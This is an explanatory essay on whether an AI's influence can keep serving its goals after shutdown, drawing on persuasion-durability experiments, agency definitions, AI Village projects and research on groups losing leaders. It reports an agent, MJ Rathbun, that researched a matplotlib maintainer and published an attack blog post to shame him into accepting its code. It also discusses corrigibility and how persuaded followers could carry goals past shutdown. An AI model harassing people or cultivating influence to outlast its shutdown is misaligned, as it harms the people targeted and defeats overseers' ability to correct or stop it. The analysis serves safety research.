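# Whether an AI's influence can keep pursuing its goals after the AI is shut down

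## What would count as pursuing a goal without its originator

An AI that has argued with people, published text, given instructions and made agreements leaves the results behind when it stops running, and some of them may continue to serve its goals. Research on AI shutdown is mostly about whether an AI system would let people switch it off, not about these lasting effects. The *originator* is the agent, human or AI, whose goals the influence first served. Its *dispersed influence* is the part of its effects that sits in other people, texts, instructions and commitments, outside its direct control. A *carrier* is one kind of thing that holds such influence. The few AI cases are recent, and most of the evidence concerns human originators, such as founders who died, leaders who went to prison and authors whose books outlived them.

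### What one agent left behind

In one of the better documented cases, from February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a computer and online accounts with very little supervision. Its operator had told it to find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected its code, the agent researched him and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its own blog, apparently to shame him into accepting the code. Shambaugh's reconstruction, in The Shamblog's series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, places the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity, during which the agent also posted an apology. By his account, the operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously. Slashdot's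 *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the agent's profile on GitHub, the site where it submitted code, carried a notice that it would "cease all activity indefinitely", and that the operator deleted the virtual machine and server behind it.

A fair amount stayed behind:

- The agent's public record. Shambaugh asked GitHub to leave the account up so that people could see what had happened.
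- Sympathisers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh had seen sided with the agent, he wrote in a post that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, reproduces. That is the target's own impression and not a survey.
- Press coverage, some of it wrong. Ars Technica retracted an article about the affair after its reporter used AI and ended up with invented quotations from Shambaugh, as he recounts in an earlier post on The Shamblog.
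- A cryptocurrency called RATHBUN, which somebody created an hour or two after the story took off on the forum Hacker News. Shambaugh suspects opportunists with no link to the agent.
- The "soul document", a plain-English file that set the agent's personality. The operator and Shambaugh both published it, so anyone can load it into a new agent.

It is still unclear how far the agent acted alone. The Shamblog gives 75% to the agent having written the attack without direction, 20% to the operator having directed or approved it, and 5% to a human posing as an AI. If the operator directed the attack, the operator was the originator, and shutting down the agent would not remove the originator.

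### Lasting, continuing, steering

The items on that list differ in kind, so it would be too simple to say that the agent's influence lives on. If someone read the attack, decided that matplotlib's maintainers are petty gatekeepers and never acted on that opinion, the effect merely lasts. *Retention* is the share of an initial effect that researchers can still detect after a given time, and experiments on persuasion have measured it for many kinds of message.

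Trading in the RATHBUN coin counts as continuing activity because people could keep doing it without the agent running. But the trading did nothing to get the rejected code into matplotlib, so its *goal fidelity*, the degree to which continuing activity still serves the originator's goal, was about zero from the start. *Drift* is the loss of fidelity in activity that at first served the goal.

For activity to still be steering toward the goal, somebody would have to take up the rejected change, submit it under a human name if the project refuses code from AI agents, and rewrite it or look for allies if the maintainers turned it down again. Shambaugh's account of the shutdown describes no one doing this. Shambaugh himself plainly did adjust his conduct to events, spending hours on the day of the attack drafting a rebuttal before the agent's version became accepted.

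Audience figures obscure these distinctions. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns* reports, citing unnamed US officials and security researchers, that nearly 80,000 people followed accounts that Iranian-run AI agents had set up to pose as ordinary Americans. That number measures only reach. All of those followers may have scrolled past the posts, or a few hundred may now campaign on their own, and these outcomes would leave very different effects after the agents were shut down.

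### The disturbance test

The usual test for telling steering from mere continuation comes from "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), an early paper in what became cybernetics, by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow. Under this test, behaviour is goal-seeking in the strong sense when it is guided by feedback, meaning that the remaining distance from the goal controls what the system does next. A torpedo that homes in on its target qualifies. A snake striking at a frog also aims at something, but on their account the strike is too fast to correct once it has begun. Much dispersed influence is similar, because someone aimed it but it can no longer be adjusted.

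Alex Flint generalised the idea in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, even when something knocks it off course. An observer can identify such a system by pushing it and watching where it ends up, without having to find a mind or a plan inside it.

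*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a more demanding definition. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. More precisely, a system is an agent if its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, would have been different under at least one other relationship between actions and outcomes. This test changes the link between actions and outcomes, whereas Flint's changes the state of the world.

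The two tests give different results for simple objects such as a thermostat. If someone opens a window in January, the thermostat keeps the heater on longer, until the room is back at 20 degrees. It therefore passes Flint's test, within the limits of what the heater can do. But if the heater is replaced with a cooling unit on the same switch, the thermostat responds to a cold room by making it colder. Kenton and colleagues discuss this case. Designers who knew about the swap would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent, but the thermostat alone does not. The situation after an AI is shut down is very similar. A device it left running could still make the narrow corrections built into it, but the AI would no longer be there to redesign the device if conditions changed.

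A falling rock is a weaker example of pursuing a goal. It reaches the ground from any window, and a gust of wind changes only where it lands. Flint's definition covers a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley, and it may partly cover the rock too. But if an awning is in the way, the rock stays on the awning. Its path doesn't depend on what the landing will cause, so it fails the test in *Discovering Agents* completely. Reaching the same place every time when nothing interferes is weak evidence of pursuing a goal.

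A group of volunteers can pass both tests, but the result can depend on which goal they are tested against. In the AI Village, a project run by the research initiative AI Digest, AI agents are given computers, a group chat and open-ended goals. For a week in February 2026, their goal was to adopt a park and get it cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that they chose Devoe Park in the Bronx and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco and collected 13 sign-ups (a language model wrote the summary, which warns of possible inaccuracies). Late in the week, one agent found that their documents for Devoe Park gave the address of Fort Independence Park, three miles away, and the agents corrected dozens of files. If they had been switched off the day before, volunteers could have arrived at the wrong park. Volunteers who worked out the mistake and travelled to Devoe Park would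 have been steering toward the agents' plan. Volunteers who stayed and cleaned Fort Independence Park would have missed the plan but still met the goal as AI Digest had worded it.

Somebody has to state the goal before the test, and the answer can depend on how broad that statement is. For example, the project's first documented clean-up took place in Philadelphia, in neither of the chosen parks, after a woman called Alice read the agents' articles and went out by herself.

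The test also doesn't show why people pursue an end. It can establish that they are steering toward it, but they might have held that end before the originator influenced them. Alice may already have been someone who picks up litter. Crediting the originator requires comparing what people do with what they would have done without it, and that comparison is usually harder to get than the disturbance. *Goal-directed action* is action that changes course when circumstances change in order to reach the same end. It counts as dispersed influence only if the originator helped to bring it about.

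### The four jobs of a coordinator

One person can steer alone. A group needs somebody to connect what one member learns with what the others do. That somebody is the *coordinator*, who may be the originator or a replacement, and the role comes down to four jobs:

- noticing changes, as when the agent found the wrong address;
- dividing the work, including dropping some of it. San Francisco's parks department wanted three to four weeks' notice, so the agents postponed Mission Dolores and put their effort into Devoe;
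- settling disputes about what to do and whose version stands;
- recruiting, which in the park project Alice did better than the agents. Their formal requests for human helpers got no replies, while she spread the word on Tumblr and brought a group of four.

AI systems can now do several of these jobs for each other. *Building a fully automated political ads agency* (Bohrnsen, 2026) describes AI-run advertising agencies that were each given $100 a week to win subscribers for a newsletter. Each had a "boss" that split the budget, an "analyst" that studied the results, and a "critic" that judged the finished ads and ordered revisions. By the fourth week, the agencies were bringing in nearly three times as many subscribers as in the first, at less than half the cost per subscriber. Humans still handled recruiting. They filled the roles and dropped the agency running on the Kimi model after two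 weeks of poor numbers.

Agents can coordinate without a single boss. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026) describes how a dozen agents added 211 entries to one shared file in a day. Each announced in the chat which numbers it was taking and fetched the latest version before saving its own. With this convention and a chat room, the agents divided the work and avoided most disputes.

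"Without the originator" and "without any coordinator" are different conditions, though many loose arguments about shutdown confuse them. Followers who lose a founder and appoint a successor meet only the first condition. The AI Village's first project is a small example. According to the project history on AI Digest, four agents began raising money for charity on 2 April 2025. By 24 April three of them had left and the staff had brought in others, and the campaign still closed in May with $1,984. But one original agent stayed throughout, and the agents that left were replaced. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026), written by an outside observer of the Village, calls it closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment, and no one reran the campaign without replacing the agents that left.

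The park clean-ups come a little closer to that. They took place over a weekend, apparently while the agents were not running, and the volunteers had already arranged among themselves on GitHub who was coming and when. But the pause lasted only a few days, the plan was still fresh, and the agents were due back.

### Two expectations

The case for expecting influence to scatter begins with those four jobs. Circumstances change, and a plan that nobody updates fits them less well each month. People who took up the cause also had reasons of their own. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes how 23 people gathered in San Francisco in June 2025 for an event that AI agents had organised. According to *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo, one of the helpers, had volunteered mainly because it sounded interesting and she was curious what would happen. That kind of curiosity is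 enough to bring someone to a single event. Without a coordinator, followers each adjust to local conditions and private motives, and nothing keeps their adjustments consistent with one another. Opponents can also keep learning and responding after the originator has lost the ability to reply. On this view, only the originator was directing these effects toward a goal, so after shutdown many of them may last without together amounting to the pursuit of one.

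Those who expect influence to persist point out that a person who has really adopted a goal can notice, plan and recruit, even when facing problems the originator never foresaw. A committed follower can take over any coordinating work the originator did. Followers can also coordinate without knowing each other if they have read the same text and can guess what other readers will do. Instructions can provide for circumstances in advance, and agreements can bind parties who no longer care about the goal. An AI might also prepare its followers more thoroughly than any human founder could, since it can hold many conversations at once and leave each follower a detailed plan. If this view is right, shutdown removes one participant, whom the others may no longer need.

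The two sides disagree about whether anyone takes over the vacant jobs, and whether those who do still serve the originator's goal or now serve their own. They could agree on every fact about retention and still disagree about this.

### Why shutdown research cares

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, describes the conditions under which an AI system would cooperate with its programmers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. The system should tolerate shutdown, and it should not manipulate or deceive its programmers to avoid it. Because a system could comply with all this and still defeat the purpose by building a second system that does not, Soares and colleagues also required any new systems the AI creates to have the same shutdown behaviour. They could not find a utility function that demonstrably met all their conditions, and left the problem open.

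That requirement addresses one way an AI's goals could outlast it, but it does not cover people the AI has persuaded. The AI did not create them, their goals and rights do not derive from it, and they have no shutdown behaviour for it to pass on. Nobody would want an AI to try to give them any. The nearest protection in *Corrigibility* is the rule against manipulating the programmers, which does not extend to the public.

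## How long persuaded people stay persuaded

The simplest way for an AI's influence to outlast it is through people it has persuaded, since this requires only that their minds stay changed. Follow-up experiments on persuasion come fairly close to testing how a shutdown would affect this influence. Participants talk with an AI for about ten minutes, and researchers repeat their questions weeks or months later to measure how much of the persuasion has lasted without further contact from the AI.

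### Ten months after a conversation

The longest follow-up so far is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Online participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and then rated the position again. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with an AI that argued for the position, a person who argued for it, or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about something other than politics. The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by supplying information. The human persuaders included crowd workers, professional fundraisers and four world champions in debating. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants who or what they were talking to.

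In September 2026 the researchers invited all of the roughly 4,050 participants back, and 2,782 answered the same questions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation (median 10). Among these people, the AI's effect relative to the control group had fallen from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

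The AI's remaining 1.9 points have a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3, so some effect remained, but it may be tiny. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered the follow-up, and almost a third of the participants did not return. However, people who had talked with an AI returned at about the same rate as those who had talked with a human, and the AI's lead over humans remained after the researchers corrected for dropouts.

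The AI kept 14% of its effect, and the humans kept 5%. This is a little surprising, because psychologists have generally found that opinions last longer when people have thought hard about the arguments. The AI answered within a second, in 294 words on average, which left people less time to come up with objections. Hackenburg and colleagues note that its effects might therefore have faded faster than the humans', but they found no sign of this. They also argue that an effect still visible after months can't be explained only by participants saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

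### Shorter follow-ups

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. When they followed up with some of the participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. Of 5,198 participants, 3,412 returned after five weeks. By then the chatbot's effect had dropped from 0.363 to 0.206 on a five-point scale, or 57% of its original size. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case kept 56% of its effect, so in this experiment using an AI did not make the persuasion last longer.

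Some effects fade much sooner. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats chatted for five minutes with a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. They felt warmer toward Republicans immediately afterwards, but most of this effect disappeared within a week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an effect on party preference of 0.8% one week after a voice conversation with the model, and −0.72% one week after an AI audio clip.

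Two recent experiments found no decay after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view if the rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for a stricter one if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned, ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower went from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over time, but the difference between 7.0 and 6.8 is not statistically significant. Extreme ratings also tend to move toward the middle when people repeat them, which is the same direction the chatbot argued for. Teng and colleagues report that their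 checks ruled this out as the explanation, though the sample is small.

The other experiment, reported in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026), was meant to make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. An AI led half of the 400 participants through examples and questions about intellectual humility, while the rest had an unrelated conversation of the same length. On a seven-point questionnaire, the first group's scores rose by 0.19 points more than the other group's. Two weeks later the gap was practically the same, at 102% of its original size.

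The best-known claim of lasting AI persuasion comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for about eight minutes. In the first study, belief on a 100-point scale fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, and it had not measurably risen again ten days or two months later. A clear effect remained even when the 14% who dropped out were assumed to have returned to their old beliefs. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues posted a correction to the data that revised the samples to 748 and 1,346 people. Its summary still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasts two months.

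Before chatbots, studies of human persuasion had also found both lasting and fading effects. In deep canvassing, a canvasser has a long, non-judgmental conversation with a voter, usually on the doorstep. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments by Broockman and Kalla as evidence that such conversations durably shift political attitudes. The human persuaders in their own 2026 study had no detectable lasting effect, but they were typing to strangers and only some of them canvassed for a living, so the result does not overturn the doorstep findings. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, whom they also cite, found that political advertising had small effects across 59 experiments, regardless of the message, sender or audience, so there was less persuasion to fade. *Examining Long-Term Effects of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Recommendation Messages* describes parents in Japan whose intention to have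 their daughters vaccinated rose after they read statistics, with or without a personal story. Four months later the increase had worn off, whichever message they had read.

### A fast fall and a slow tail

A half-life makes follow-ups of different lengths comparable. It is the time in which half of the remaining effect disappears, on the assumption that the rate of decay stays constant:

half-life = time elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(effect at the start ÷ effect at the end)

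In the 2026 follow-up, the persuasive effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months, a half-life of about 3.6 months. In the 2025 figures, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, a half-life of only 0.7 to 0.8 months.

| Experiment | Outcome | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left | Half-life if decay is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments | 2 weeks | No measurable loss | – |
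| Mahjabin and Baten | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | 102% | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Policy opinions | 1 month | 36–42% | 0.7–0.8 months |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration opinions | 5 weeks | 57% | 1.4 months |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | No measurable loss | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Policy opinions | 5–10 months | 14% | 3.6 months |

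No single half-life fits the two Hackenburg studies. If effects halved every 0.8 months, the 12.9 points would have shrunk to about 0.002 after ten months, too small for any survey to detect. A half-life of 3.6 months would have left 83% after the first month, about twice what the 2025 study found. Sampling error doesn't explain the difference, because the ends of the confidence interval around the 1.9 points correspond to half-lives of about 2 and 5 months. Even if everyone had answered after only five months, the half-life would be 1.8 months, still more than twice 0.8.

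Together, the two studies suggest that much of the effect disappears within weeks and the rest fades slowly. Joining their results into one curve, with roughly 40% of the effect left at one month and 14% or 15% at ten, gives the slow part a half-life of six or seven months. This pattern is unproven, because the studies used different people, issues and models, and no one has measured the same participants at both one month and ten.

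The average change in opinion can also level off at the same value in two different ways. Everyone might keep a small part of the change the AI caused, or most people might return to their old opinion while a few keep nearly all of the change.

### Why some effects last longer

These studies probably disagree less than they seem to. At the 2025 study's rate of decay, about a third of an effect would disappear in two weeks, and Mahjabin and Baten could easily have missed a loss of that size. They measured an effect of 0.19 points, and their estimate of the change between the two measurements has a margin of error of about 0.09 points either way, so a loss of nearly half would also fit their data. The study of moral judgments had only 47 people at the follow-up, so it was even less able to detect such a loss. Finding "no detectable decay" after two weeks is therefore compatible with most of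 the effect disappearing within a few months.

The conspiracy study's result is harder to explain away. At the same rate of decay, less than a fifth of its 16.8-point effect would have been left after two months, but the margin of error allows for a change of only about 2.3 points.

One difference is what people hear after the conversation ends. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* attributes the quick fading of warmth to feelings about the other party that people build up over years and that the media presumably reinforce every day. Opinions on immigration or taxes are built up and reinforced in a similar way. A person who has given up a particular conspiracy theory may encounter its defenders less often, although some of the theories in the study, such as those about the 2020 US election, were well known.

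The studies also differed in what the AI argued about. Costello and colleagues had it answer the specific evidence each participant had offered. Rapport does not seem to have been essential, since in *Just the Facts* (2026) a single tailored message without a conversation reduced belief by 10.3 points more than the control, compared with 13.1 for the full dialogue. The AI in Hackenburg's 2026 study relied more on the number of claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Someone who has lost their main reason for a belief may have no other reason ready, while someone who heard 37 arguments for a policy may have to remember some of them to stay convinced. This is a guess, and testing it would take an experiment that varies the kind of argument and measures belief months later.

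Repetition may matter more than any of this. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the real-world consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk with AI, since the effect of one conversation shrinks so much. Whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect is not yet known. If they do, a running AI can renew its influence whenever it starts to fade, and shutting the AI down stops it from reinforcing the views of people it has already persuaded or persuading new ones.

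### From opinion to action

People can hold an opinion for years without acting on it. In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, or with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

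About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was still detectable. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0. The data rule out that much more than a third of the lead survived, but a small effect could remain. The effect on opinions was still detectable after twice as long, though the comparison is rough because this experiment involved different participants and a single charity.

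There are other signs that opinion and action come apart. Hackenburg and colleagues refer to earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were sometimes uncorrelated, and in which fact-heavy conversations, the kind that change opinions most, did less to produce real political action. In Hong Kong, the shift in moral judgments lasted two weeks while the chatbot's overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the same acts disappeared. (Participants who had heard the case for stricter standards did favour more punishment at the follow-up, so even this result is untidy.)

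Persuasion's effect on people's choices isn't always the first to fade. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), 576 people in the US picked products before and after a conversation about sustainability. An animated AI character moved them toward greener products more than a text chatbot did. Only 287 returned two months later, and the clearest remaining difference from the control group was among people who had talked with a beluga whale character.

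An AI with a long-term goal would usually need more from people than a single choice. The HPV vaccine in the Japanese study, for example, takes several injections over a period of weeks. A parent who acts on the message but loses the intention after the first appointment leaves the child only partly vaccinated.

### New cases

Even a person who stays persuaded and is willing to act will have to decide what to do without the AI as circumstances change. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this.

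In three sessions over four weeks, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed each item with a chatbot that could search the web, and then judged new items alone. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while the AI was helping. When participants judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The decline came almost entirely from fake items that people took for real.

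The study doesn't show that the chatbot damaged anyone's judgment. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any contact with the AI, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence on the AI or tiredness may have caused the larger drop. Only 67 of the 105 recruits finished with usable data, and no comparison group did the same tasks without a chatbot. But there was no sign that people learned to do the tasks themselves, even though the AI had just shown them how a dozen times.

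If the AI correctly convinces someone that a picture of a meeting in Davos is fabricated, that belief doesn't help them judge the next picture, which shows a riot in San Francisco. Knowing how the AI reached its answer would help, but a person can accept the answer without learning the method.

A lasting opinion is not enough to make the actions of an AI's supporters goal-directed. Someone who talked with the chatbot in the tuition experiment may still agree, five weeks later, that undocumented students should pay the in-state rate. If the legislature then offers that rate in exchange for closing a scholarship fund, the opinion does not settle whether to support the bill. An AI that was still running could say which part mattered more to its goal, but after shutdown its supporters have to use their own priorities.

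Persuasion does sometimes carry over to new subjects. After Costello's participants talked with the AI about one conspiracy theory, their belief in others it had never mentioned also fell slightly, by about 3 points. Participants in Mahjabin and Baten's study practised a general habit of mind, and the gain lasted two weeks, though it was measured by how they described themselves on a questionnaire. In the news study, people tended to be better at spotting fakes by themselves at the start of a session if the chatbot had asked guiding questions, and worse if it had given the answer away at the outset. These correlations come from exploratory analyses of many conversational strategies, so they may not hold up. If they do, an AI that wanted its followers to manage without it would have to teach them, which takes longer than convincing them.

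### The few who stay committed

The effects described so far are averages, but an originator may not need to keep the average person persuaded. A remaining effect of 1.9 points could mean that everybody moved by 1.9 points, or that one person in twenty moved by 38 points and the rest returned to their original opinions. In the second case, a million conversations would leave 50,000 people with a substantially different opinion, and a movement can start with far fewer.

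People respond unevenly. In the humility experiment, 14.5% of those who had the relevant conversation improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 4.5% of the control group, and individual changes also varied more. In Hackenburg's 2026 study, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI. In *Just the Facts*, 75 of 324 conspiracy believers ended up on the doubting side of the scale, compared with 3 of 197 in the control group.

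But all these counts date from right after the conversation, so they don't show whether the same people were still convinced months later. Crossing the middle of the scale also takes little commitment, since someone who goes from 45 to 55 and never thinks about the subject again still counts.

The available follow-up evidence on people with strong views does not support the idea that AI turns people into devotees. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, the little warmth towards opponents that remained after a week was strongest among the most extreme partisans. The AI had made them slightly less hostile but had not given them a new cause. Strong commitments also limited the AI's effect in the conspiracy study, where people who rated their theory as most important to their worldview moved by about 6 points, well below the average.

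If a few people kept nearly all of the change, data like Hackenburg's should show it. The follow-up answers of people who talked with an AI would include more very large shifts than the control group's. The published results compare averages, but the data are public, so someone could check.

No experiment of this size could find very rare converts. When researchers see no cases in a group, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of people in it. Even if all 2,782 returning participants had talked with an AI and none had become a devoted campaigner, the rate could be one in 930, or about 1,100 people per million conversations. The researchers also asked participants for ratings on a scale and offered them a pound to give away, but did not check whether anyone had become a campaigner.

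The participants were also poorly suited to this question in some ways. They were strangers to the AI, and the researchers paid them to take part and randomly assigned what they talked to. Random assignment makes the averages trustworthy, but committed followers tend to select themselves by returning to the same source day after day. We can learn little about them, or about the attachment some users formed to GPT-4o, from one 14-minute chat about policy. The argument from a committed minority therefore still stands, mostly because the experiments never tested it.

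How far a few people can get depends on the goal. One enthusiast can load MJ Rathbun's soul document into a new agent or get a park cleaned, as Alice did in Philadelphia. Keeping a law in place or changing how a country votes takes many more people, and somebody has to organise them. Even devoted followers of the same AI can disagree about what its goals would require in a situation it never discussed, and it can no longer tell them who is right.

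## What happens to groups that lose their leader

Followers who disagree about what an absent originator would have wanted need a way to settle the question, and an organisation can provide one. Unlike scattered believers, its members also have defined roles, such as treasurer or branch secretary, so they can replace the person who did a job without working out again what the job was. A succession rule lets them replace the leader too. The organisation can use its income to pay people whose enthusiasm has worn off. Members who meet every week notice when somebody stops coming, which keeps even the half-convinced attending.

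Money alone can do much to keep a group going after it loses its leader. A US-Colombian operation killed Pablo Escobar, head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993, and the cocaine trade went on. Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), attributes this to profit, which attracts a steady supply of people willing to run a cartel even at great risk. He argues that groups that exist for a cause have more trouble replacing a leader, because members often depend on the founder to explain what the cause requires. After the arrest of Andreas Baader, who led the far-left Red Army Faction in West Germany, his would-be successors may have been better managers, but they never had his standing as an ideologue. Rivalry between the two styles of leadership divided the group.

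How much a group loses also depends on which of the coordinator's jobs its leader was still doing. Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting*, argues that removing a leader is most likely to work while that leader still performs certain functions, and that the functions a leader performs change as the organisation changes. For example, a founder who once did all the recruiting may do little except give speeches ten years later.

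### When a group can hold a goal of its own

A group needs more than officers and a bank account to be able to pursue goals. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit describe an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and acts on the two together. A group can meet this standard if its members have a way of forming beliefs and goals as a group, keeping them reasonably consistent and acting on them.

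Keeping them consistent is harder than it sounds. Suppose three volunteers take over the Devoe Park clean-up from the AI agents. They vote on everything, and they agree to go ahead if and only if the city has given permission and enough people have signed up.

| | Has the city agreed? | Have enough people signed up? | Should we go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
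| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each volunteer's answers are consistent, but the majority holds that both conditions are met and that the clean-up should not go ahead. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to questions that are logically connected in this way if it meets three conditions. It must accept any consistent opinions the members may have, count all members equally, and settle every question by the same rule, using only their opinions on that question.

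The volunteers can avoid the contradiction by treating some questions differently. They could vote only on permission and turnout and let those results settle the decision, in which case the clean-up goes ahead although two of the three are against it. Or someone could point out the contradiction after a trial vote and ask the others which answer they want to give up. Either way, the group's position is no longer just the sum of its members' positions, and the group can correct a plan that has stopped making sense.

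When a leader has the final word, a group's positions are usually consistent enough, because they are one person's opinions. The group can therefore run for years under its founder without a procedure for keeping its positions consistent, and its members may discover that they lack one only when the founder has gone.

### Armed groups after a leader's death or capture

Most of the statistical evidence on the sudden loss of a leader concerns armed groups, because governments have killed or captured hundreds of their leaders, a practice researchers call "decapitation".

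In *When Heads Roll* (2009), the political scientist Jenna Jordan collected 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a group lost its top leader or someone just below. She counted a removal as a success if the group was then inactive for two years. Only 17% met that test, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Groups that lost leaders were less likely to fall apart than groups that never did (53% against 70%), according to Jordan's summary in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?*

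The 17% and the 53% are compatible because they are shares of different totals, removals and groups. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) gives the number of organisations as 96, and 53% of 96 groups and 17% of 298 removals both come to about 51 collapses. The average group lost about three leaders but could collapse only once. Small groups collapsed most often, in 54% of cases where the group had fewer than 25 members, compared with 9% where it had more than 10,000.

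Price reached the opposite conclusion from 207 groups that were active between 1970 and 2008. He used a survival model, the kind of statistics that medical researchers use to compare how long patients live with and without a treatment. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that had not, depending on how long he assumed the effect to last. The effect was largest for young groups. In one version of the model,

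risk of ending, relative to a group that kept its leader = e^(2.17 − 0.073 × years)

which gives 8.8 in a group's first year and about half that after ten. At around twenty years, he writes, losing a leader may make no difference at all. (The formula still gives a ratio of about 2 at that age, so he is presumably allowing for the uncertainty in the estimate.)

*Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) compares the successes and failures among 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders, 46 of which succeeded. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when the government killed or captured a leader than in a year when it tried and failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These effects are large, since only about 9% of campaigns ended in any given year.

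In *The Wane of Command*, Rigterink (2020) studied American drone strikes in Pakistan and found that groups carried out more attacks after a strike killed their leader than after one missed.

| Study | Cases | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan (2009) | 298 removals, 1945–2004 | Groups that never lost a leader | Collapse | 53% of groups, against 70% |
| Price | 207 groups, 1970–2008 | Groups that had not lost a leader, year by year | Last attack, followed by two quiet years | 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely |
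| Johnston | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns, 1975–2003 | Failed attempts | End of the campaign that year | 27 points more likely |
| Rigterink | Drone strikes on leaders in Pakistan | Strikes that missed | Number of attacks | Up 48% to 70% in three of the next six months |

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about how soon a group has to end. In Price's data, only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years, so most would have failed Jordan's test too. He thinks her test is too strict, because a group can be fatally weakened and still take years to end. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, replies that if a group declines ten years after losing its leader, something else may have caused it. Both points seem right, so the long-term figures are more relevant but less reliable than the short-term ones.

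The studies also differ in whether they measure the end of a campaign or the end of the organisation behind it. Johnston's example of a group that depended on one man is the Janatha Vimukthi Peramuna (JVP), a communist movement that rose against the Sri Lankan government in 1971 and again in 1987. Each time the authorities captured its leader, Rohana Wijeweera, his subordinates failed to carry out the operations he had planned, and the army soon defeated them. But the JVP survived and turned to elections, and in 2024 its leader Anura Kumara Dissanayake became president of Sri Lanka. A study of campaigns would count the two uprisings as defeats, even though the organisation is now more than half a century old.

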